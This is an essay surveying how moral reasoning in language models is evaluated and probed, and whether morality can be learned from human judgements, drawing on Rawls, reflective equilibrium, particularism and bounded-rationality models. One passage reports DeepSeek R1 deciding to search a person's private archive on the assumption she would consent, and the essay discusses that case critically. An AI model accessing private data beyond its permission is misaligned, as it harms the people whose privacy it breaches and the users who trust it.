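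Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that such lists measure reasoning. A model can earn credit for mentioning a consideration that didn't affect its conclusion, and lose credit for using one it didn't mention. MoReBench also adjusts its scores for length so that models can't score higher just by writing more, but this rewards short traces that cover the listed points and show little of the reasoning.

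Kierans and colleagues distinguish two abilities that tests often fail to separate: predicting how a population will judge a case, and applying a moral theory by finding the features of the case that the theory treats as relevant and deriving a verdict from its principles. A model can have either ability without the other. It might predict that most people condemn the refund lie but be unable to explain what a classic utilitarian should say about it, or it might give a correct utilitarian defence of an act that most people find appalling. Deriving verdicts correctly would show that a model can reason with a theory, but not that the theory is correct or that the model uses such reasoning when nobody asks for it.

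A reasoning trace is also only text that the model has produced. When DeepSeek R1 decided to search Chloe's private archive, it wrote that she "would likely consent". That reasoning may have led to the decision, or the model may have been going to decide that way regardless and produced the kind of sentence that usually comes before such a decision.

### Reading a model's internal numbers

Researchers with access to a model's internals don't have to rely on what it writes. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called *activations*. A *linear probe* is a simple formula that tries to read something from them, such as whether the sentence is about a moral matter:

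*P*(moral) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w** · **x** + *b*))).

Here **x** is the list of activations, **w** is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. Researchers train the weights on labelled sentences and leave the model unchanged. Suppose there are only two activations, **w** is (0.6, 0.8) and *b* is −1. A sentence with activations (2, 1) scores 1.2 + 0.8 − 1 = 1, so the probe gives a 73 percent chance that it is moral. A sentence with activations (1, −0.5) scores −0.8 and gets 31 percent. We can picture **w** as an arrow among the activations, which researchers call a *direction*. The further a sentence lies along it, the more "moral" the probe rates the sentence.

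In an early study, Schramowski and colleagues examined how the language model BERT numerically represents short phrases about everyday acts. They looked for the direction along which the phrases varied most. Acts people approve of tended to lie towards one end and acts people condemn towards the other, so the researchers called it a "moral direction". BERT had learned from ordinary text, and nobody had trained it to judge acts. But a single direction gives only a degree of approval, so it can't distinguish an act that is bad because it hurts someone from one that is bad because it is disloyal.

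Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, looked for finer distinctions in three small open base models, which lack the further training that makes a chatbot. The largest had about 7 billion parameters. Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe for each of the five moral foundations and for liberty, the disputed sixth, and trained each one on 32 pairs of sentences. In each pair, one sentence was moral and the other was neutral but otherwise similar.

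The cosine similarities between the six directions would be close to 1 if the models only detected moral content in general, and close to 0 if the foundations had nothing in common. The average in the main model was 0.26, which puts the directions about 75 degrees apart. Six probes for non-moral properties, such as tense, topic and grammar, averaged 0.013, so they were almost exactly at right angles. The moral foundations therefore seem to be mostly distinct but to share something. This may be emotion rather than morality, because sentences about cruelty and betrayal are also more emotional than neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the experiment didn't test for this.

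The theory behind the foundations also predicts that they fall into two groups, one for protecting individuals and the other for holding groups together. The directions showed no sign of this grouping. But there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would happen by chance one time in ten.

### What is in a dilemma besides its parts?

Reblitz-Richardson then trained probes on dilemmas that set one foundation against another. In one that sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more pain. Any two directions define a plane, and Reblitz-Richardson asked how much of the dilemma's direction lies in the plane defined by care and authority. If the dilemma's direction is drawn as an arrow of length 1, that share is the square of the length of the arrow's shadow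 on the plane.

On average, the two moral foundations in conflict in a dilemma accounted for about 12 percent of the models' representation of it. Two uninvolved foundations accounted for 4 percent, and a random plane would account for 0.1 percent. So the representation draws on the foundations in conflict, but they don't account for most of it. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the moral tension itself rather than a judgement that has already resolved it.

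The first half of that finding is more secure than the conclusion. The missing 88 percent could include anything that distinguishes the dilemmas from the neutral sentences, such as emotion or a more complicated plot. Some of it must also be error. When Reblitz-Richardson retrained the probes for single foundations on resampled sentences, the new directions typically had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the old ones. Since 0.8² is 0.64, a slight change in the data can produce a direction that is about one-third unexplained by the earlier one, and the dilemma probes had half as much training data.

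### Why a readable direction may go unused

A probe, which is a detector trained on a model's activations, can show that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe might detect that a sentence is about betrayal even though the model's moral verdict depends on something else.

In Reblitz-Richardson's main model, the probes already worked well at the first layer, where the model has done little to combine the words of a sentence, so they may largely be detecting vocabulary. Running them on the scenarios of Schröder and colleagues would help test this. If a probe gives nearly the same result for "to shame him" and "to shave him" when both refer to an elder, it is responding to the word "elder" rather than to the wrong done to him.

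To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to interfere with it. If **w** has length 1, they can erase it from the activations by replacing **x** with

**x**′ = **x** − (**w** · **x**)**w**.

In the invented example, **w** · **x** is 2, so (2, 1) becomes (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The probe now gives this sentence, and every other one, the same score of −1. The model then continues its computation with the altered numbers. If its verdicts on betrayal change, and erasing a random direction has no such effect, the model was relying on that information. If nothing changes, the model may not have been using the direction, or it may also store the same information elsewhere.

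This kind of evidence exists for some other behaviours. Reblitz-Richardson cites work by Arditi and colleagues, who found that a single direction controls whether chatbots refuse a request. For the six foundations, the main evidence is still the geometry. Even a successful experiment of this sort would show only that the model uses a representation of betrayal in reaching its verdict. To learn whether it uses that representation well, for instance by giving betrayal less weight when the friend was planning a murder, we would have to go back to its verdicts on particular cases.

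### Reasonable instead of correct

If we go back to testing models on cases, we need a way to mark their answers. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers and found that 52 compared models' verdicts with a reference standard, usually human judgements. They think this is a mistake for most moral questions, because reasonable people disagree about them and there may be no single correct answer. Combining everyone's judgements doesn't help much, since different methods give different results.

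One proposal is that models should be reasonable, as people in a diverse society expect each other to be. On this account, a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can support them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. Other people can predict what such an agent will do and cooperate with it even if they disagree with it.

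The proposal suits the contested cases well. When 55 of 100 people think Priya was wrong to tell her flatmate's parents that he had dropped out, it makes little sense to mark a model down for siding with the other 45. People who disagree about the verdict may still agree that both answers are reasonable. The proposal would also catch faults that a score for verdicts misses, such as a model that approves of Nora's lie but condemns the same lie when the liar is named Daniel.

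But somebody still has to decide where the acceptable range ends, and that is a moral question. If popularity decides it, the test is descriptive again, and the two people who defend reading out the diary are unreasonable by definition. Philosophers could decide it instead, but they would be making normative claims that others can dispute. Consistency has the same difficulty, because we can't say whether a model treats similar cases alike until we know which differences matter. Changing Nora's name clearly shouldn't matter, but it is harder to say whether a lie to a brother and a lie to an employer should receive the same verdict. People can still agree more easily on a range and a list of clear similarities than on a correct answer to every dilemma, so the proposal seems an improvement, though it relies on moral ground truth more than it first appears to.

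The requirement of adequate reasons bears most directly on imitation. Snoswell and colleagues insist that a model's stated reasons should be the ones that actually support its verdict, and they found no paper in their survey that had checked this. A researcher could check it without probes by giving DeepSeek R1 the case of Chloe's archive again, adding that she has refused every such request in the past. If the answer is still yes, it did not depend on her likely consent. If the answer is no, and the model keeps responding correctly as the researcher changes other facts in cases it has never seen, it becomes hard to say what more we would want from reasoning.

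## Can right and wrong be learned from what people judge?

Nearly all moral models learn from human verdicts or human writing. If the people a model learned from were wrong, it could respond to changed facts just as a careful person would and still be badly wrong about what to do. Whether a machine could learn what is right from such sources depends on some old philosophical problems and a newer one about computation.

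### A perfect predictor of imperfect judges

Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no moral questions have right answers, and the majority gets 900 of them right. A model that always predicts the majority's answer has a held-out accuracy of 100 percent but gets only 90 percent of the questions right. Another model matches the majority on 950 questions, so its held-out accuracy is 95 percent, but that figure doesn't show how many questions it gets right. It gets 950 right if its 50 disagreements are all on questions where the majority is wrong, and 850 if they are all on questions where the majority is right. In the first case, training it to match the majority more closely would make it get fewer right.

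Philosophers usually trace this problem to David Hume, who doubted that we can derive claims about what ought to be from claims about what is. We can't conclude that the refund lie was wrong just because people judge it to be wrong. We need another premise, such as "most people are right about lies", which is also a normative claim.

Moral judgements can't be checked independently, as Talat and colleagues argued about Delphi. This weakens the argument that judgements can be evidence of what is right without entailing it, much as thermometer readings are evidence of temperature. We trust thermometers because we can check them against other instruments and boiling water.

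Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, describes the problem as *epistemic luck*, which means reaching a true belief by good fortune. A purely bottom-up system's moral beliefs depend entirely on its training data. If the system is right, it is by luck, because with bad data it would have believed the opposite just as readily. Olson's example of bad luck is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Within 15 hours it had both called feminism a "cult" and said it loved feminism, and Microsoft took it down the same day.

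As it stands, this argument would also imply that a program trained on correctly labelled photographs recognises giraffes by luck, since it would have called them zebras if the labels had been swapped. But it isn't luck, because the people who label the photographs reliably know what a giraffe looks like. Learning from data is a matter of luck only if the data could easily have been wrong. That is plainly true of a chatbot that learns from strangers on Twitter, but less obviously true of a model that learns from thousands of people that it is wrong to hit someone with a bat.

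### Guard rails, and who builds them

Olson wants to give systems a few moral first principles, such as one against harming others, that training data can't overturn. A system would accept a learned moral norm as knowledge only if it could trace the norm to one of these principles. Olson calls this task the *norm grounding problem*. If a troll wrote that some group should be hated, the system could record that the troll holds this view without adopting it.

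Conventions, by contrast, such as wearing a suit to a meeting, can only be learned from how other people behave, so a system should learn them from the data. There can still be a moral reason to follow some conventions. Which side of the road a country drives on is arbitrary, but once everyone drives on the right, there is a moral reason to do the same.

To test whether a system distinguishes harm from breaches of convention, Olson adapts a questionnaire from developmental psychology that asks whether an act would become acceptable if an authority said so. Olson's version trains a system on correct labels, then on the same cases with the labels flipped. The second batch also includes bogus exceptions, such as "you can harm others in a coffeeshop". The system passes if it changes its verdicts about conventions but not about harm. Olson describes the test but does not run it on any system.

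Someone must first sort the test cases into moral and conventional ones, and Delphi's developers cited research that finds no coherent line between the two. Passing the test also shows only that a system keeps its principles, which would be a fault if those principles were mistaken and the flipped labels were correct.

Olson also raises the objection that the first principles are themselves testimony. They come from the programmers, so the system depends on luck in its programmers instead of luck in its data. Olson replies that the principles should be abstract enough to depend less on any one society's outlook. But abstract principles are widely acceptable partly because they leave so much open. A slaveholder could accept "do not harm people" and deny that slavery harmed anybody whose interests counted. Olson agrees that a system needs a lot of experience to learn what counts as harm, and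 in a slaveholding society much of that experience would come from slaveholders.

### Whose judgements, and made how?

Another response is to be more selective about the judgements. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), the philosopher John Rawls proposed starting only from the *considered judgements* of *competent judges*. A competent judge has at least average intelligence, knows the relevant facts, listens to reasons on both sides, tries to correct for personal biases, and can imagine what the interests at stake mean to the people who have them. Rawls didn't define competence by a judge's moral views, because it would be circular to choose judges for accepting a theory and then cite their judgements in its favour.

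Even a competent judge can make a hasty or self-serving judgement, so Rawls also set conditions on the judgements themselves. Crowdsourced data meet some of these conditions.

| Rawls's condition | Crowdsourced data |
|---|---|
| The judge has nothing to gain or lose | Usually met |
| The dispute is real | True of most forum posts, but not of the Moral Machine |
| The judge has looked into the facts and heard every side | Forum commenters hear one side, and ETHICS workers may see one sentence |
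| The judge feels certain | Most datasets have no record of confidence |
| Competent judges at other times and places agree | ETHICS workers checked one another's labels, but few studies ask again later |

Rawls then looked for principles that would lead anyone who applied them consistently to the same verdicts. A principle gains support if competent judges still accept it after open discussion. It also gains support if they decide that one of their particular judgements was mistaken when the two conflict. Crowdsourcing leaves out this step. Researchers do discard labels, but normally because workers disagree about them, not because the labels conflict with a convincing principle.

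Rawls later developed this idea into *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person adjusts principles and judgements to each other until they fit. According to Beisbart and Brun's *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (2024), Nelson Goodman first proposed the method for justifying rules of inference, and Rawls named it and brought it into ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that people have considered judgements at every level of generality, from particular cases to first principles. Somebody could therefore revise even the judgement "Harming people is wrong", which Olson would put beyond revision.

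### Letting principles push back

"Adjust until they fit" is vague, and Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned it into something a computer can run. An agent has a set of *commitments*, which are the sentences it accepts, and a *theory*, which is a consistent set of principles. The program scores each combination of commitments *C* and theory *T* by

*Z* = α_A × account(*C*, *T*) + α_S × systematicity(*T*) + α_F × faithfulness(*C*, *C*₀).

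*Account* measures how closely the commitments match what the theory implies. *Systematicity* is higher if a few principles have many implications. *Faithfulness* falls if the agent drops or reverses any of its initial commitments, *C*₀, but adding new ones doesn't lower it. The three weights add up to 1.

The program finds the theory with the highest score for the current commitments, then keeps that theory fixed and finds the commitments with the highest score. It repeats these two steps until neither changes anything. It must eventually stop because there are finitely many combinations and no step can lower the score.

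Beisbart and colleagues demonstrate this with seven abstract sentences, including two general ones that each imply or rule out some of the others. Suppose the sentences are about deception, and the two general ones are "Deceiving someone is wrong exactly when they have a fair complaint about it" and "Every lie is wrong".

| Judgement | On the fair-complaint principle | If every lie is wrong |
|---|---|---|
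| A shop may not mislead customers with true statements | True | Left open |
| The woman may lie to the armed men at her door | True | False |
| The customer's refund lie is wrong | True | True |
| Nora's lie about the surprise party is wrong | False | True |
| It is wrong to tell a dying man that his missing son is safe | Left open | True |

Leila starts with the first three judgements and also believes that every lie is wrong, which contradicts her view of the woman at the door. With weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness, the program has her give up "every lie is wrong" and adopt the fair-complaint principle. She also concludes that Nora's lie was fine, though she had no view on it before.

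A model trained on labels can do only part of this. Ordinary training searches for a pattern that fits the labels, which resembles the step of looking for a theory. It has no second step in which a good pattern counts as evidence against a label.

Omar starts with all five judgements in the table and neither general principle. The two principles now fit his judgements equally well, so the program breaks ties at random. In one run he believes that every lie is wrong and condemns the woman at the door. In another he accepts the fair-complaint principle and approves of her lie. Both results have the highest possible score, and the method gives him no reason to prefer either.

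Beisbart and colleagues also ran the program from 500 random starting points, and it reached the highest possible score 95 percent of the time. When they varied the weights instead, it did so 88 percent of the time. These figures can't show that the results are morally correct, because the score doesn't measure moral correctness.

Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative because it starts from what people already believe. The model shows that how conservative it is depends on the weights. If faithfulness to initial commitments has a high weight, a slaveholder will keep most of his. If it has a low weight, almost any judgement can be given up for the sake of a neat theory, including some that should have been kept. Beisbart and colleagues don't claim to know the right weights, and they point out that earlier writers on the method mostly ignored the question.

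People who use reflective equilibrium carefully may reach different conclusions. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated a community in which every member was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but the members rarely converged on a small number of equilibria. A machine that learned from such a community would still need a way to choose between the members' considered views.

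### Is there a pattern to learn?

Learning right and wrong from people's judgements assumes that right acts have something in common that a learner could pick up. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that they must, because we learn words like "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of cases and then apply them to new ones. We could not do this unless the cases followed some pattern that we can describe without moral words. Extreme particularists deny that there is any such pattern, but if they were right, nobody could have learned the words.

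Our judgement of an act can reverse more than once as we learn more facts. In one example, we hear that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. We then learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and judge it right. Finally, we learn that many more people died as a result, and judge it wrong again.

Learning theory can put rough numbers on the argument. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, gives a standard formula for how many labelled examples a learner needs:

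*n* = (1/ε) ln(|*H*|/δ).

Here |*H*| is the number of rules the learner considers, ε is the acceptable error rate and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. The formula holds if one of the rules is correct and the examples are a random sample of the cases the learner will face.

Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts might matter to a verdict, and a rule can count each fact for an act, against it or not at all. There are 3²⁰ possible rules, or about 3.5 billion. A learner needs about 250 examples for a 95 percent chance of an error rate below 10 percent. If each of the 190 pairs of facts can also interact, so that one fact strengthens or cancels the other, the learner needs about 2,300 examples.

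If moral verdicts follow no pattern, knowing the verdict on one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of facts doesn't help predict the others. A learner who guesses on unfamiliar combinations would need to have seen about 80 percent of them to be right 90 percent of the time. No child has had that much moral instruction. So the argument works against a morality with no pattern at all, but it doesn't rule out holism about reasons, as long as context changes the force of reasons in fairly regular ways.

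Dancy answers the charge in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), arguing that learning from instances doesn't require the kind of similarity that only a believer in principles could accept. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dancy compares moral knowledge to knowing the word "and". We say that two and two make four, that John and Mary lifted a boulder, and, to a child up in the middle of the night, "And what do you think you are doing?" Dancy thinks these uses have no common core, yet people who know the word understand new ones easily. Similarly, someone who has seen cruelty matter in many cases knows what sort of difference it can make, and so what to look out for next time. They don't have to assume it will make the same difference.

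Language models make this reply more plausible than it may have seemed in 1999. They use "and" fluently, though no one gave them a rule for it. But they can do this only because the uses of "and" are related in ways that training can exploit. Their success suggests that a learnable pattern may be too untidy to state as a principle, but not that learning is possible without a pattern.

Dancy had also suggested that neural networks might show how somebody could classify cases without principles. Marcello Guarini tested the idea by training small recurrent networks, which read a description one piece at a time, on cases of killing and letting die. He gave them no rule such as "killing counts against an act". In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he uses the networks to cast doubt on Dancy's suggestion. To classify new cases, a network has to treat some as more alike than others,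 and Guarini thinks short statements about what counts for or against an act can describe these similarities. A network without explicit principles can therefore still behave in a way that principles partly describe. Results from networks this small are only limited evidence about how people think.

Some philosophers argue that a wise person can judge entirely new cases only by having a complete set of principles without exceptions, even if the person can't state them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one reply, that moral wisdom is a skill that covers a wide range of cases but can fail in entirely new ones, which would also describe many trained models.

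A learner also has to assume that some patterns are more likely than others. Stenseke explains this with the *no free lunch theorem*, which implies that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible pattern. In the example above, we assumed that 20 facts might matter and that they interact only in pairs. If we had left out whether a promise was made under threat, we would have made a moral mistake before training began. Stenseke thinks the real problem with moral machine learning is justifying such assumptions, more than the amount of computing it takes.

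Even if a model finds a pattern, it may be a pattern in what people call wrong rather than in what is wrong. Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument shows at most that moral words are learnable. A child in a slaveholding society also learns to use these words, but learns to call slavery acceptable.

### What should a learner aim for if the ideal is out of reach?

A machine with a correct moral theory might still be unable to apply it. Stenseke illustrates this with a salad bar of 30 ingredients, some of which are delicious alone but revolting together. There are over a billion possible salads, so considering them all at one per second would take about 34 years. A charity choosing the best combination of 30 projects would have just as many options to consider if any project could affect the value of any other, as when a clinic is useless without a road.

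Other parts of moral reasoning are hard too. Calculating the exact probability of a consequence from a large network of causes is, in general, at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a fast method, and approximating it is also hard in general. For some kinds of open-ended planning with incomplete information, no algorithm can always find the answer. Following rules is quicker, but somebody first has to work out which rules are good.

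Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. However, most of these results concern the worst cases, and many real dilemmas are much easier. A car doesn't have to solve moral problems in general to brake for a pedestrian, and Stenseke accepts that the results may have little bearing on many practical systems.

Stenseke's *Moral Tractability Thesis* is that limits on computation constrain moral thought, and that a theory meant to guide someone should set only problems they have the resources to solve. But a theory can explain what makes acts right without being a method for choosing them. A utilitarian can believe that the right act is always the one with the best outcome, and also that people who constantly try to calculate which act that is will do worse than people who keep their promises. Limits on computation restrict what we can reasonably ask of an agent, which may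 be less than what would be best.

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, describe the choice that a limited agent faces. *Breadth*, *b*, is the number of individuals or groups it tracks separately, plus the number of relationships between them. *Depth*, *H*, is how many steps ahead it looks. In their simplest model, an agent with a budget *B* must satisfy

α*b* + β*bH*ᵖ ≤ *B*,

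where α and β are costs and *p* sets how quickly looking further ahead becomes expensive. If α, β and *p* are all 1 and the budget is 60, an agent with a breadth of 5 can look 11 steps ahead, while one with a breadth of 20 can look only 2 steps ahead.

One illustration of the consequences uses a small social network with two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links them. A moderator can sanction only the extremists, or the connector as well. A sanction immediately makes people less polarised, but it also creates resentment, which spreads.

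| Steps considered | Sanction the extremists only | Sanction the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

Higher numbers are better. A moderator that looks only two steps ahead will sanction the connector and miss the backlash that follows. Its *regret*, the loss compared with the best choice, is about 0.32. A moderator with too little breadth can make the same mistake. If it groups the extremists with the connector, it has to treat them alike, and looking further ahead won't help.

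Kanwal and colleagues conclude that machines shouldn't simply imitate human judgements, because these reflect people's limited time and attention. They argue that a machine with more resources should consider more people and look further ahead than we do. This seems right for some errors. If people approve of a policy only because they overlooked what it will do in ten years, a model has no good reason to copy their approval.

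But regret has to be measured against a standard, and the framework assumes that the true moral value of every outcome is already known. That value is a sum of welfare over time, with later welfare counting for less. The framework treats moral rules as shortcuts that reduce the number of options to consider. Many deontologists would reject this, since they think breaking a promise can be wrong even when it would produce more welfare. Resource-rational contractualism also explains rules as shortcuts, but its ideal is what everyone would agree to. Agents' limited resources don't determine which of these ideals they should approximate.

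If a machine learns the standard from human judgements, the gap between "is" and "ought" comes back. In the social network example, welfare falls when anyone is polarised and when neighbours disagree. Suppose the "extremists" are abolitionists in a slaveholding society and the moderates are their neighbours who tolerate slavery. The formula and the numbers stay the same, so even a moderator with unlimited breadth and depth would sanction the abolitionists.
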